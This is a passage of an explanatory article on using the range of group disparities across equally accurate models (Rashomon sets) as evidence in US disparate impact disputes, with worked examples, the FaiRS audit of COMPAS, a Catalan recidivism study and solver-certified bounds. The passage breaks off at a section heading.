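# Using the range of fairness across equally accurate models as evidence in discrimination disputes

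## Disparate impact law and the fairness range of a set of models

Employers, lenders and courts use statistical models to predict which applicants will do a job well, which borrowers will repay and which defendants will be arrested again. These tasks rarely have one best model. Many models make about the same number of mistakes but about different people, so the gap in selection rates between men and women, or between Black and white applicants, can vary considerably from one model to another. Researchers can compute the smallest and largest group disparity among all models of a given kind that predict about equally well, and the interval between these two values is called the fairness range.

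The range matters in court because judges in US discrimination cases similarly ask whether the defendant could have met its needs with a practice that did less harm to the protected group. How well a computed range answers that question depends on details of both the legal test and the computation.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the three steps

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which includes treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, and the plaintiff need not prove intent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, covers both. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (2008) opens with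 the rule on treatment, which bars an employer from refusing to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin".

The Supreme Court introduced the disparate impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for work outside its lowest-paid department, the only one where it had employed Black workers. Both requirements excluded Black candidates at a much higher rate than white candidates, and the company had no evidence that either predicted job performance. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without a discriminatory motive. An employer could keep a requirement with this effect only if it was related to job performance, a test the Court called business necessity. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in the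 Civil Rights Act of 1991, codified at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k).

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) sets out three steps for a case under that subsection. The plaintiff must first show that a practice has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group. The employer may then defend the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs. Lawyers call such an alternative a less discriminatory alternative.

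In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe the same sequence for a loan, since lending and housing statutes support similar claims. A rejected applicant shows that a lender approves men and women at different rates. The lender replies that its credit score predicts default with reasonable accuracy. The applicant then produces an equally accurate score with a smaller gap between the sexes. Laufer and colleagues also explain that scholars expect most disputes over algorithms to be about disparate impact because developers seldom set out to discriminate and often keep protected traits out of a model's inputs, which makes disparate treatment claims hard to bring.

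*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) represents the steps on a graph, where each model is a point with its group gap on the horizontal axis and its prediction error on the vertical axis. The plaintiff's proof of disparity fixes how far to the right the contested model lies. The employer's defence of business necessity fixes its height, because the employer argues that the business needs predictions at least this good. A less discriminatory alternative is any obtainable model to the left of the contested one and no higher. Cen and colleagues add that the employer must be able to find it without undue hardship, a condition the graph doesn't show. The lower end of a fairness range shows how far to the left the models at a given height extend.

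The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has long used a rule of thumb to judge whether a disparity is large enough to need justification. Under this four-fifths rule, from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). An employer that hires 60 percent of male applicants and 40 percent of female applicants fails this test because the ratio of the two rates is two thirds.

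The four-fifths rule is only a screen. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. The guidelines that contain the rule are now in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, declared in June 2026 that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate impact claims.

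### Models that predict equally well

To turn "equally accurate" and "less discriminatory" into quantities, take a dataset $S$ of $N$ people. For person $i$, $x_i$ holds the features a model may use, such as test scores or past payments, and $y_i$ records the true outcome: 1 if it is positive (the person did the job well, say) and 0 if it is not. A model $h$ turns the features into a prediction $h(x_i)$, also 1 or 0. The model class $\mathcal{H}$ is the family from which a model may be chosen, for example all linear scores with whole-number weights, or all decision trees up to a certain depth. A model's loss is the share of people for whom its prediction is wrong:

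$$L(h) = \frac{|\{\, i : h(x_i) \neq y_i \,\}|}{N}$$

The vertical bars count the members of the set between them, here the people about whom the model is wrong.

Let $h_0$ be the reference model, normally the one with the lowest loss in the class. The loss tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how much worse than $h_0$ another model may predict and still count as equally accurate. The Rashomon set contains every model that meets this condition:

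$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \varepsilon, S) = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le L(h_0) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 compared equally good models with different explanations of the same data to the witnesses in the film *Rashomon*, who give conflicting accounts of the same events.

Setting the tolerance above zero makes statistical sense because a model that performs second best on the available data may perform best on new people. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) therefore argue in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that ruling out such a model over a small difference in training error is indefensible. They suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ from the uncertainty in the estimate of a model's performance, for instance from a confidence interval. Title VII contains no such formula. The closest provision in the EEOC guidelines is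 a duty to prefer the selection procedure with the lesser adverse impact among those that are "substantially equally valid", and lawyers disagree about how much accuracy, if any, this requires an employer to give up.

Next comes the disparity. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the two groups and $|G_1|$ and $|G_2|$ for their sizes. The selection-rate gap, which computer scientists also call the statistical parity difference, is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions:

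$$d_{SP}(h) = \frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{i \in G_1} h(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{i \in G_2} h(x_i)$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people whose true outcome is positive. With $G_1^+$ and $G_2^+$ for those members of each group,

$$d_{EO}(h) = \frac{1}{|G_1^+|}\sum_{i \in G_1^+} h(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|G_2^+|}\sum_{i \in G_2^+} h(x_i)$$

In hiring, the selection-rate gap compares all male applicants with all female applicants, while the equal opportunity gap compares qualified men with qualified women. A positive value for either gap means the model selects the first group more often, which is an advantage if selection means a job and a disadvantage if it means a prediction of default or rearrest.

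The fairness range is the interval from the smallest to the largest value of the chosen gap $d$ over the Rashomon set:

$$\left[\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \varepsilon, S)} d(h), \;\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \varepsilon, S)} d(h) \;\right]$$

Each end of the range is the solution to a constrained optimisation problem. A computer searches the model class for the smallest gap to find the lower end and the largest gap to find the upper end, rejecting every model whose loss exceeds $L(h_0) + \varepsilon$. The researcher therefore doesn't have to list every model in the Rashomon set, which can be too many to store. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) set up the problem this way in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* and add a sparsity limit, which caps the model's size to keep it readable. They take the reference loss from the best model they can find without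 the cap, so a tighter cap can narrow the range but never widen it.

Because the gaps are signed, the lower end of the range may not be the fairest value. If a range runs from −5 to 20 points, the model at −5 favours the other group, and a court would be most interested in the models nearest zero. Some values within the range may not belong to any model, since the definition guarantees only that there is a model at each end.

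### Why equal accuracy leaves room for different group outcomes

It may seem odd that two models with nearly the same loss could treat groups very differently. Marx and colleagues prove a bound that shows how much freedom there is. For any model $h$ in the Rashomon set, the share of people on whom $h$ and the reference model disagree is at most twice the reference model's loss plus the tolerance:

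$$\frac{|\{\, i : h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i) \,\}|}{N} \;\le\; 2L(h_0) + \varepsilon$$

There are only two possible predictions, so exactly one model is wrong wherever the two disagree. The share of people on whom they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The reference model's error rate is $L(h_0)$ and the other model's is at most $L(h_0) + \varepsilon$, which gives the bound $2L(h_0) + \varepsilon$.

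How much a good model can disagree with the reference model depends mostly on the reference model's accuracy and much less on the tolerance. As Langlade and colleagues illustrate, if the reference model is wrong for 10 percent of people, an equally accurate model can disagree with it on up to 20 percent of people. If the reference model is wrong for 25 percent, the two can disagree on up to half. When nobody can predict an outcome well, the choice among good models can therefore decide the result for many people.

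A small example from Marx and colleagues reaches this limit. There are 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination of answers. Everyone with exactly one "yes" has a positive outcome, and everyone else has a negative one. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right. The four best classifiers each get a different combination wrong, so each misclassifies 25 people. Any two of them disagree on 50 percent of people, which is twice the 25 percent loss with a tolerance of zero. For each of the 100 people, at least one of the four gives a different prediction from the others.

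Now suppose that the first feature coincides with group membership, so that the 50 people who answer "no" form one group and the 50 who answer "yes" form the other. Half of each group has a positive outcome. Two of the four classifiers then select the first group at a rate 50 percentage points higher than the second, and the other two do the reverse. All four are 75 percent accurate. The fairness range runs from −50 to 50 points, and none of the four best classifiers has a gap of zero.

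Real data also leave room to choose among models of similar accuracy. Marx and colleagues tested linear classifiers on records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. A model only 1 percent less accurate than the best one made the opposite prediction for more than 17 percent of defendants. For 44 percent of all defendants, the prediction depended on which model within that 1 percent margin was chosen.

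When two models disagree mostly about members of one group, and mostly in the same direction, their selection-rate gaps differ. If the two groups are of equal size, changing the predictions for 1 percent of all people can move the gap by up to 2 points. Even with no tolerance for additional loss, an alternative to a reference model with a 10 percent loss can disagree with it about up to 20 percent of people, which could shift the gap by as much as 40 points. This is an upper bound, and one has to search the model class to find out whether any model reaches it.

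### One hundred applicants

In a small example of how the range behaves, two groups of 50 people apply for a job. The first group has 30 qualified applicants and the second has 20. A perfect model selects all the qualified applicants and nobody else, so it selects 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. Although it makes no mistakes, it has a selection-rate gap of 20 points and fails the four-fifths screen.

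Suppose for now that any pattern of selections is available. Each error then switches the prediction for one person, and since each group has 50 members, each switch moves the gap by 2 points. Rejecting a qualified member of the first group or accepting an unqualified member of the second narrows the gap, and the opposite errors widen it. If the employer can tolerate 5 errors among the 100 applicants, the fairness range is 10 to 30 points, so some gap is unavoidable. If the employer can tolerate 10, the range is 0 to 40 points and the gap can disappear.

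Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They measure a model's usefulness to the firm as $U = \mathrm{TPR} - \lambda\,\mathrm{FPR}$, where TPR is the share of qualified people whom the model selects, FPR is the share of unqualified people whom it selects, and $\lambda$ is the weight the firm gives to selecting the wrong person. If the first group has the higher share of qualified members, a model with zero gap and at least equal usefulness exists exactly when the firm's own model scores no higher than

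$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1 - BR_2)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and $BR_1$ and $BR_2$ are the shares of qualified people in each group. For the 100 applicants, with $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is 0.8, and a model reaches it with exactly 10 errors. An employer whose model is right less than 90 percent of the time therefore cannot point to the different qualification rates alone as a reason why the gap had to exist. Laufer and colleagues think that this mathematical limit will seldom help a firm, because few real models are accurate enough to run into it.

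They also warn that a point on such a diagram need not correspond to a model anyone could reasonably build. The calculation assumed that the employer could switch the prediction for any single person at will, and it used the true outcomes to decide whom to switch. A real model must apply one rule to everybody on the basis of their features. So suppose instead that the model class contains just three rules:

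| Rule | Errors among 100 applicants | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 24 points |
| B | 5 | 18 points |
| C | 9 | 6 points |

With at most 5 errors allowed, only rules A and B qualify, and the fairness range is 18 to 24 points. Without the restriction, a gap of 10 points was possible at the same number of errors, but no rule in this class achieves it. The lower end of a fairness range therefore depends on the class of models considered.

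The range also depends on which model the tolerance is measured from. In the unrestricted case, the reference model made no errors, so a limit of 5 errors was a tolerance of 5 percentage points. In the class of three rules, the best model makes 4 errors, so the same limit is a tolerance of 1 point. An analyst who kept the tolerance at 5 points would include every rule with up to 9 errors, which would add Rule C to the Rashomon set and change the range to 6 to 24 points. Two experts could therefore both report "the range at a 5-point tolerance" for these applicants, with one meaning 10 to 30 points and the other 6 to 24.

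The choice of gap can affect the result just as much. The perfect model selects every qualified applicant in both groups, so its equal opportunity gap is zero, while its selection-rate gap is 20 points. If any 5 errors are allowed, an employer could reject 5 of the 30 qualified members of the first group, which gives an equal opportunity gap of about −17 points. It could instead reject 5 of the 20 qualified members of the second group, which gives a gap of 25 points. The equal opportunity range therefore includes zero while the selection-rate range does not, even though the applicants and the permitted errors are the same.

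Models with the same selection-rate gap can differ in ways that matter to the people concerned. With 10 errors, the employer can close the gap by rejecting 10 qualified members of the first group, which moves the equal opportunity gap from zero to −33 points, or by accepting 10 unqualified members of the second, which leaves it at zero. Results under the four-fifths rule can also differ for the same gap, because the rule uses the ratio of the selection rates. A gap of 10 points gives a ratio of exactly 0.80 if the rates are 50 and 40 percent, and 0.83 if they are 60 and 50 percent.

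### Three arguments from a range

In the earlier case, where any pattern of selections is available and 5 errors are acceptable, the range is 10 to 30 points. If the employer has deployed a model that makes 4 errors and has a gap of 28 points, lawyers on both sides can use the range.

The employer can argue that the disparity was unavoidable because the whole range lies on one side of zero. Every model accurate enough for the job selects the first group more often, by at least 10 points. In Langlade and colleagues' framework, pleading business necessity means asserting that all high-performing models in the class have a disparate impact on a specific group.

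The plaintiff can answer that most of the disparity was avoidable, because an equally accurate model with a smaller gap exists. To make this argument, the plaintiff needs only one model inside the tolerance with a gap well below 28 points, not the whole range. The lower end of the range shows how much the gap could be reduced, here by 18 points.

A plaintiff may also argue that someone deliberately chose the deployed model. At 28 points, it is near the worst end of the possible range, and the plaintiff can argue that a developer with so many equally accurate models to choose from would not end up there by accident. This is an allegation of intent, which moves the case from disparate impact towards disparate treatment.

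## The COMPAS audit: a deployed score outside the range

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) first proposed using the fairness range to make the business necessity defence precise. An auditor computes the range of disparities across models that perform about as well as the organisation's own. If any of these models has a much lower disparity than the organisation's, the defence fails.

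Coston and colleagues had regulators in mind. A financial regulator might ask whether a lender could have offered more loans to minority applicants without affecting default rates. An employment regulator might ask whether résumé-screening software rejects under-represented applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. Coston and colleagues tried the method on consumer bank loans and on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions).

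### How FaiRS finds the ends of the range

Their algorithm, FaiRS (Fairness in the Rashomon Set), looks for the smallest disparity among models whose loss stays under a cap $c$:

$$\min_{Q}\; d(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(Q) \le c$$

In an audit, the cap on loss is the deployed model's loss, rather than the lowest loss in the class, plus the tolerance. The random mixture $Q$ assigns a probability to each of several models, and each prediction comes from one model drawn with those probabilities. $d(Q)$ and $L(Q)$ are the average disparity and loss over these draws.

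FaiRS replaces the cap with a penalty for exceeding it. This gives a single quantity called the Lagrangian:

$$\Lambda(Q, \mu) = d(Q) + \mu\,[L(Q) - c], \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

The penalty $\mu$ determines how much a model must reduce the disparity to make up for extra loss. The algorithm alternates between choosing a model and adjusting the penalty.

For a fixed penalty, choosing the model is an ordinary classification task with altered labels and weights. Take yes-or-no predictions and the selection-rate gap. Giving person $i$ a positive prediction instead of a negative one changes $d + \mu L$ by

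$$w_i = s_i + \frac{\mu\,(1 - 2y_i)}{N}$$

where $s_i$ is $1/|G_1|$ for members of the first group and $-1/|G_2|$ for members of the second. The term $s_i$ is the effect on the gap. The other term is the effect on the loss, which falls if the person's true outcome is positive and rises if it is negative. FaiRS relabels everyone with a negative $w_i$ as 1 and everyone else as 0, weights each person by the size of $w_i$, and trains a classifier on the result. For models that produce risk scores, it cuts the score at many thresholds and treats each cut as a yes-or-no prediction.

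After each round, the algorithm raises the penalty if the loss exceeded the cap and lowers it if the loss was below the cap. The final mixture weights the models from all rounds equally. The search ends when neither a different mixture nor a different penalty would improve the Lagrangian by more than a preset margin. To find the largest disparity, a researcher runs the same procedure with the sign of $d$ reversed.

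### What mixtures add

The example of the 100 applicants shows how a mixture arises. Accepting someone from the first group adds 0.02 to the gap, and each error is penalized by $\mu/100$. If $\mu$ is below 2, lowering the gap is always worth an error, so the best response is to reject the whole first group and accept the whole second group, which produces 60 errors and a gap of −100 points. If $\mu$ is above 2, lowering the gap is not worth an error, so the best response is the perfect model, with no errors and a gap of 20 points.

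Neither response makes exactly the 5 errors allowed. The algorithm moves back and forth across the penalty of 2, and its average settles on a mixture that uses the perfect model eleven times out of twelve and the extreme model once. This mixture averages 5 errors and a gap of 10 points, the lower end of the range for these applicants.

Coston and colleagues show that a mixture of at most two models is always enough. The probabilities only have to sum to one and keep the average loss under the cap. A linear problem with two conditions has a best solution with at most two non-zero entries. But the mixture only has to meet the cap on average. In the example, one applicant in twelve would be assessed by a model that ignores qualifications and selects by group, which no employer could defend.

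Mixtures are less troubling when both models meet the cap. If the computer uses model $h_b$ with probability $q$ and model $h_a$ otherwise, then

$$d(Q) = (1-q)\,d(h_a) + q\,d(h_b), \qquad L(Q) = (1-q)\,L(h_a) + q\,L(h_b) \le c$$

As $q$ rises from 0 to 1, the gap moves continuously from $d(h_a)$ to $d(h_b)$. A target gap $t$ between the two requires $q = (t - d(h_a))/(d(h_b) - d(h_a))$. Mixtures can therefore produce any gap within a fairness range, even if no single model does. In Marx and colleagues' example, an even mixture of two classifiers with gaps of −50 and 50 points has an average gap of zero and is still 75 percent accurate.

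If the computer draws one model for everybody, the actual gap is still 50 points in one direction or the other. If it draws separately for each person, the actual gap will tend to be close to zero, but two people with identical features may get different results by chance.

### The audit of COMPAS

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The score runs from 1 to 10, and the developer labels scores of 5 and above as medium or high risk. ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Among 7,214 defendants, 45 percent of Black defendants with no new offence on record within two years had a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

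In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk, a selection-rate gap of 24 points. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 and 39 percent, a gap of 12 points.

For their audit, Coston and colleagues used ProPublica's data and considered logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features were age, the number of prior offences, their squares and their product. Earlier research had found that simple models using this information predict about as well as COMPAS. A model counted as equally accurate if its loss on the training data was within 1 percent of COMPAS's.

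These models produce scores from 0 to 1, so each disparity is the average score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants. The positive-class measure covers defendants with a recorded reoffence and corresponds to the equal opportunity gap, while the negative-class measure covers defendants without one.

| Disparity measure | Smallest in range | Largest in range | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
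| Selection rate (all defendants) | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Positive class (reoffended) | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Negative class (did not reoffend) | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS has a larger disparity than any model in the range on all three measures. Coston and colleagues conclude that it fails an audit of the business necessity defence, because models with about the same loss have significantly smaller disparities. The smallest disparity in the range is a quarter of COMPAS's in the negative class and just under a third in the positive class. The selection-rate range includes zero, so some mixture of acceptable models would give Black and white defendants the same average score. But the smallest values come from separate searches, and the table doesn't show a single model that achieves all of them.

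A county defending its use of a risk score could still cite the table, because even the least disparate models gave Black defendants higher average scores than white defendants with the same recorded outcome, in both the positive and the negative class. Coston and colleagues infer that it may be impossible to eliminate these disparities without making predictions worse. A court could accept both arguments and find that most of the disparity in COMPAS was avoidable but the remaining 4 or 5 points were not, at least for logistic models of age and prior offences.

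### Why COMPAS could lie outside the range

It is strange that COMPAS lies outside the range, because Coston and colleagues measured the tolerance from COMPAS's own loss, so it automatically meets the loss cap. If COMPAS belonged to the model class, it would be in the Rashomon set, and its disparity could not exceed the maximum except through small differences between training and test data. Either COMPAS is not in the class or the search missed the true maximum.

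COMPAS is almost certainly not in the class, and Coston and colleagues acknowledge that their set may not include it. Its exact formula is secret. Many researchers describe it as a model with 137 inputs, but its developer, equivant, disputes this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which says that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. On either account, COMPAS is a different kind of model from a logistic curve fitted to age and prior offences.

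The search may also have stopped before reaching the largest disparity the cap on loss allowed. On the test data, the model at the top of the selection-rate range had a loss of 0.067, while COMPAS had a loss of 0.102. These losses are calculated from scores and are not shares of wrong predictions. That model's loss therefore seems to have been well below the cap. If any model in the class had a larger disparity, even one with a high loss, mixing in a little of it would have raised the maximum without exceeding the cap. If such a model exists, 0.120 is only the largest disparity that FaiRS found.

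The difference in loss raises another doubt. A COMPAS score is a rank relative to a comparison population, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. The loss calculated for COMPAS therefore depends on how an analyst converts ranks into numbers between 0 and 1. A poor conversion would make COMPAS look less accurate than it is, which would loosen the cap and count less accurate models as equally accurate.

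Whether COMPAS belongs to the class makes little difference to a plaintiff in a disparate impact case, because one fairer alternative is enough and a two-feature formula is easy to adopt. An argument about intent is harder to make, because the range does not describe the models COMPAS's developer was choosing from. The county's argument is also limited to the class, because a developer with more features or a different kind of model might get below 0.049 and 0.044. Other researchers have since computed bounds on the COMPAS data for other classes.

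### Missing defendants and other purposes

ProPublica's data leave out people who stayed incarcerated. This is a case of selective labels, where outcomes are observed only for people who were selected, in this case for release. Coston and colleagues had neither features nor outcomes for the missing defendants, so they did not correct for this as they had for bank loans. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the files also don't clearly indicate who was detained before trial. A judge deciding whom to detain needs a score that works for people who might be too dangerous to release, and the audit may be least informative about them.

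Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the two-year file that most researchers use. Among defendants observed for less than two years, ProPublica dropped those who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. It barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, so comparisons only among defendants who reoffended, or only among those who did not, are probably safer than comparisons of all defendants.

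A more basic problem is that the records show arrests and charges rather than crimes. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, explain that police patrol some areas more heavily than others, so the error in treating rearrest as reoffending differs by race. This weakens the claim that some disparity is unavoidable, because a model may need a disparity to predict arrests well but not to predict crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes the assumption in many defences of COMPAS that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and finds no empirical evidence for it.

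Even with perfect records, similar average loss on one outcome would not make two models interchangeable. Bao and colleagues point out that preventing flight and preventing violent crime are among the few grounds courts accept for detaining someone before trial. The two-year outcome in ProPublica's data includes non-violent offences and arrests after the original case had closed. Broward County also received separate scores for violence and for failure to appear in court, which a model of general reoffending could not replace.

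COMPAS is also used inside jails. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) describes a New Mexico jail that uses COMPAS to assign people to housing, and tests how well COMPAS predicts misconduct there. A defendant in litigation could argue that an alternative has to serve these purposes too. The plaintiff would then need to repeat the comparison for each outcome that matters to the user, or show that the user relies on the score for only one of them.

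A fairer score may also fail to produce fairer decisions. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that many judges ignore risk recommendations and may depart from them more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The audit compares scores, not the detention decisions that harm defendants.

### A new study in Catalonia

Research on recidivism has since moved to data with better measures of outcomes. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It helps staff assess prisoners for parole and changes in their conditions. The study applies the same idea to a deployed score with fuller records, but it doesn't retest the COMPAS result.

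Singh and Castillo collected data on 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, each with 43 features from the prisoner's last assessment. They defined the outcome as a return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release, rather than as rearrest. They wrote the legal rules for this outcome into an algorithm and refined it with researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice until its labels matched the researchers' labels. They tested their models on 1,881 people released in 2019.

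Their models are scoring systems with non-negative whole-number weights, which guarantees that progress in rehabilitation never raises a prisoner's score. The search starts from an accurate model and uses an extension of Langlade and colleagues' method to look for fairer models within a tolerance of 1 to 5 percentage points. It minimises the largest difference in false positive or false negative rates between any two groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The solver ran out of time before proving that any of its solutions was the best possible, so the results show disparities that can be achieved, but smaller ones may be possible.

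With a tolerance of 1 point, the search reduced the largest difference in error rates to about 5 points on the 2019 releases, compared with 15 points for RisCanvi. However, models that Singh and Castillo had trained only for accuracy already had average differences of 2.5 points in false positive rates and 5.9 points in false negative rates on the same releases. Most of the improvement over RisCanvi therefore came from retraining on more and better data, and the fairness search added little on new people.

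The comparison with RisCanvi also depends heavily on how accuracy is defined. RisCanvi was right about 71.5 percent of the people released in 2019 and the retrained models about 64.6 percent, so the fairer models look worse by the plain error rate. But only 29 percent of these people returned to prison, so a model that predicted "no" for everybody would be right 71 percent of the time, and RisCanvi missed 84 percent of those who did return. Singh and Castillo used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for people who returned and people who did not. On that measure, RisCanvi scored 55 percent and the retrained models 70 percent. Which measure a court accepts could decide a dispute over whether an alternative serves a prison's needs.

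Singh and Castillo also asked how much an individual's prediction depends on the choice of model. They collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error-rate differences. Two models drawn at random agreed on a random person 91 percent of the time. For nearly 70 percent of people, all 78 models gave the same prediction. Most of the remaining 30 percent or so had scores near the cutoff.

This is far more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person, then $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over people. If 78 models were each wrong 35 percent of the time, an average pair could then disagree about 46 percent of people. In Catalonia, the models mostly made mistakes about the same people.

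Singh and Castillo examined only the models that their solver happened to keep, so their finding may be less reassuring than it looks beside Marx and colleagues' result for COMPAS, where 44 percent of predictions depended on the choice of model. Other models in the Rashomon set could change the predictions for more people, and checking this would require a separate search for each person.

When the models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. They justify this by the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour, and they reject random draws partly because the people affected tend to dislike such draws. On the 2019 releases, this policy had a false positive rate of 27.8 percent, compared with 43.0 percent for the models trained only for accuracy. Its false negative rate was 31.1 percent, compared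 with 17.0 percent, so it would have rated more of the people who later returned to prison as low-risk when they left.

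## Certified bounds: when a study can call a disparity unavoidable

A plaintiff needs to produce only one fairer model, but a defendant's claim that a disparity was unavoidable is harder to prove because it covers every model accurate enough for the job, including those nobody has built. A search that fails to find a fairer model doesn't prove the claim. In the COMPAS audit, FaiRS may have stopped short of the true maximum, and in the Catalan study the solver ran out of time.

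The defendant needs a certified bound, which is a minimum or maximum that an optimisation solver has proved for the stated data, model class and tolerance. Langlade and colleagues computed such bounds for two kinds of simple model. They concluded that discrimination against women was "certifiably inevitable" in one set of credit records. The solver proved a bound for each sample of records, but this conclusion goes further than those proofs.

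### Listing every good model

The most direct way to prove something about all good models is to list them. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) does this for ProPublica's COMPAS data. A rule list is a short chain of if-then rules. One list in the paper predicts reoffending for men with a juvenile offence and for anyone aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences, and no reoffending for everyone else.

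With at most three rules and 64 possible conditions, there are about 33,000 candidate lists. The algorithm builds each list one rule at a time and counts the mistakes the rules have made so far. Later rules cannot undo these mistakes, so once the count exceeds the cap, the algorithm drops every list that begins with those rules. It found 23,354 lists in under 18 minutes, while an earlier method had found 40 after 100 minutes. The smallest selection-rate gap by race was 10 percentage points with a tolerance of 1 point, and 2 percentage points with a tolerance of 7 points.

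At a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the number of lists rose from 5,679 to 11,446 because predicting "no" for everybody had become accurate enough to qualify. That rule treats all groups alike, so its gap is zero. Any tolerance loose enough to admit it makes the disparity avoidable in a trivial sense.

Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) list good models in a similar way for rule sets. But Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that complete lists quickly become too long to handle. They describe faster methods that find most of the good models but don't guarantee finding all of them. Such a method could supply a plaintiff with an alternative, but it couldn't prove a defendant's claim that none exists. The method Vidal and Ferry developed with Langlade needs no such list.

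### Two searches and two caps

The solver first finds the lowest error rate in the model class. It then searches for the smallest and largest gaps under caps on errors and model size.

One of the two model classes is scoring systems, which add up whole-number points and compare the total with a threshold. Langlade and colleagues give an example that predicts which credit card clients in Taiwan will default on their next payment:

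| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payment in the most recent month | 5 |
| Late payment in the month before | 5 |
| Late payment in an earlier month | 2 |
| High payment amount in that earlier month | 2 |
| University education | 2 |
| Female | 2 |

The model predicts default if the total is above 10. It classified 84.2 percent of its training sample correctly, and it predicted default 4.6 percentage points more often for women than for men. A man who paid late in both of the last two months and scores on nothing else has 10 points, so the model predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record has 12, so the model predicts that she will default.

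To find such a model, Langlade and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and every condition is a weighted sum of the unknowns. One set of unknowns is the points $\lambda_j$ for each feature $j$, which the solver picks from 0, ±1, ±2, ±5, ±10, ±20, ±30 and ±50. The other is an error marker $z_i$ for each person, which is 1 if the model is wrong about person $i$ and 0 if it is right. Write $\tilde{y}_i$ for the true outcome coded as 1 or −1, and $x_i^\top \lambda$ for the person's total after subtracting the threshold. Two conditions link the points to the error markers:

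$$M z_i \ge \gamma - \tilde{y}_i\, x_i^\top \lambda, \qquad M(1 - z_i) \ge \tilde{y}_i\, x_i^\top \lambda$$

Here $M$ is a large constant and $\gamma$ is a small positive constant. The first condition forces the total onto the correct side of zero when $z_i = 0$, and the second forces it onto the wrong side when $z_i = 1$.

Ordinary training needs only the first condition, because a solver that minimises errors will never mark a correct prediction as wrong. A solver that minimises the gap might, because a false error marker would reverse the recorded prediction and could make the gap look smaller than it is. The second condition prevents this.

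The error markers also determine the predictions:

$$h(x_i) = y_i(1 - z_i) + (1 - y_i)z_i$$

The true outcomes are known, so this is a weighted sum of the unknowns, as are the error rate and the gap. The solver can therefore handle both exactly.

### What the solver proves

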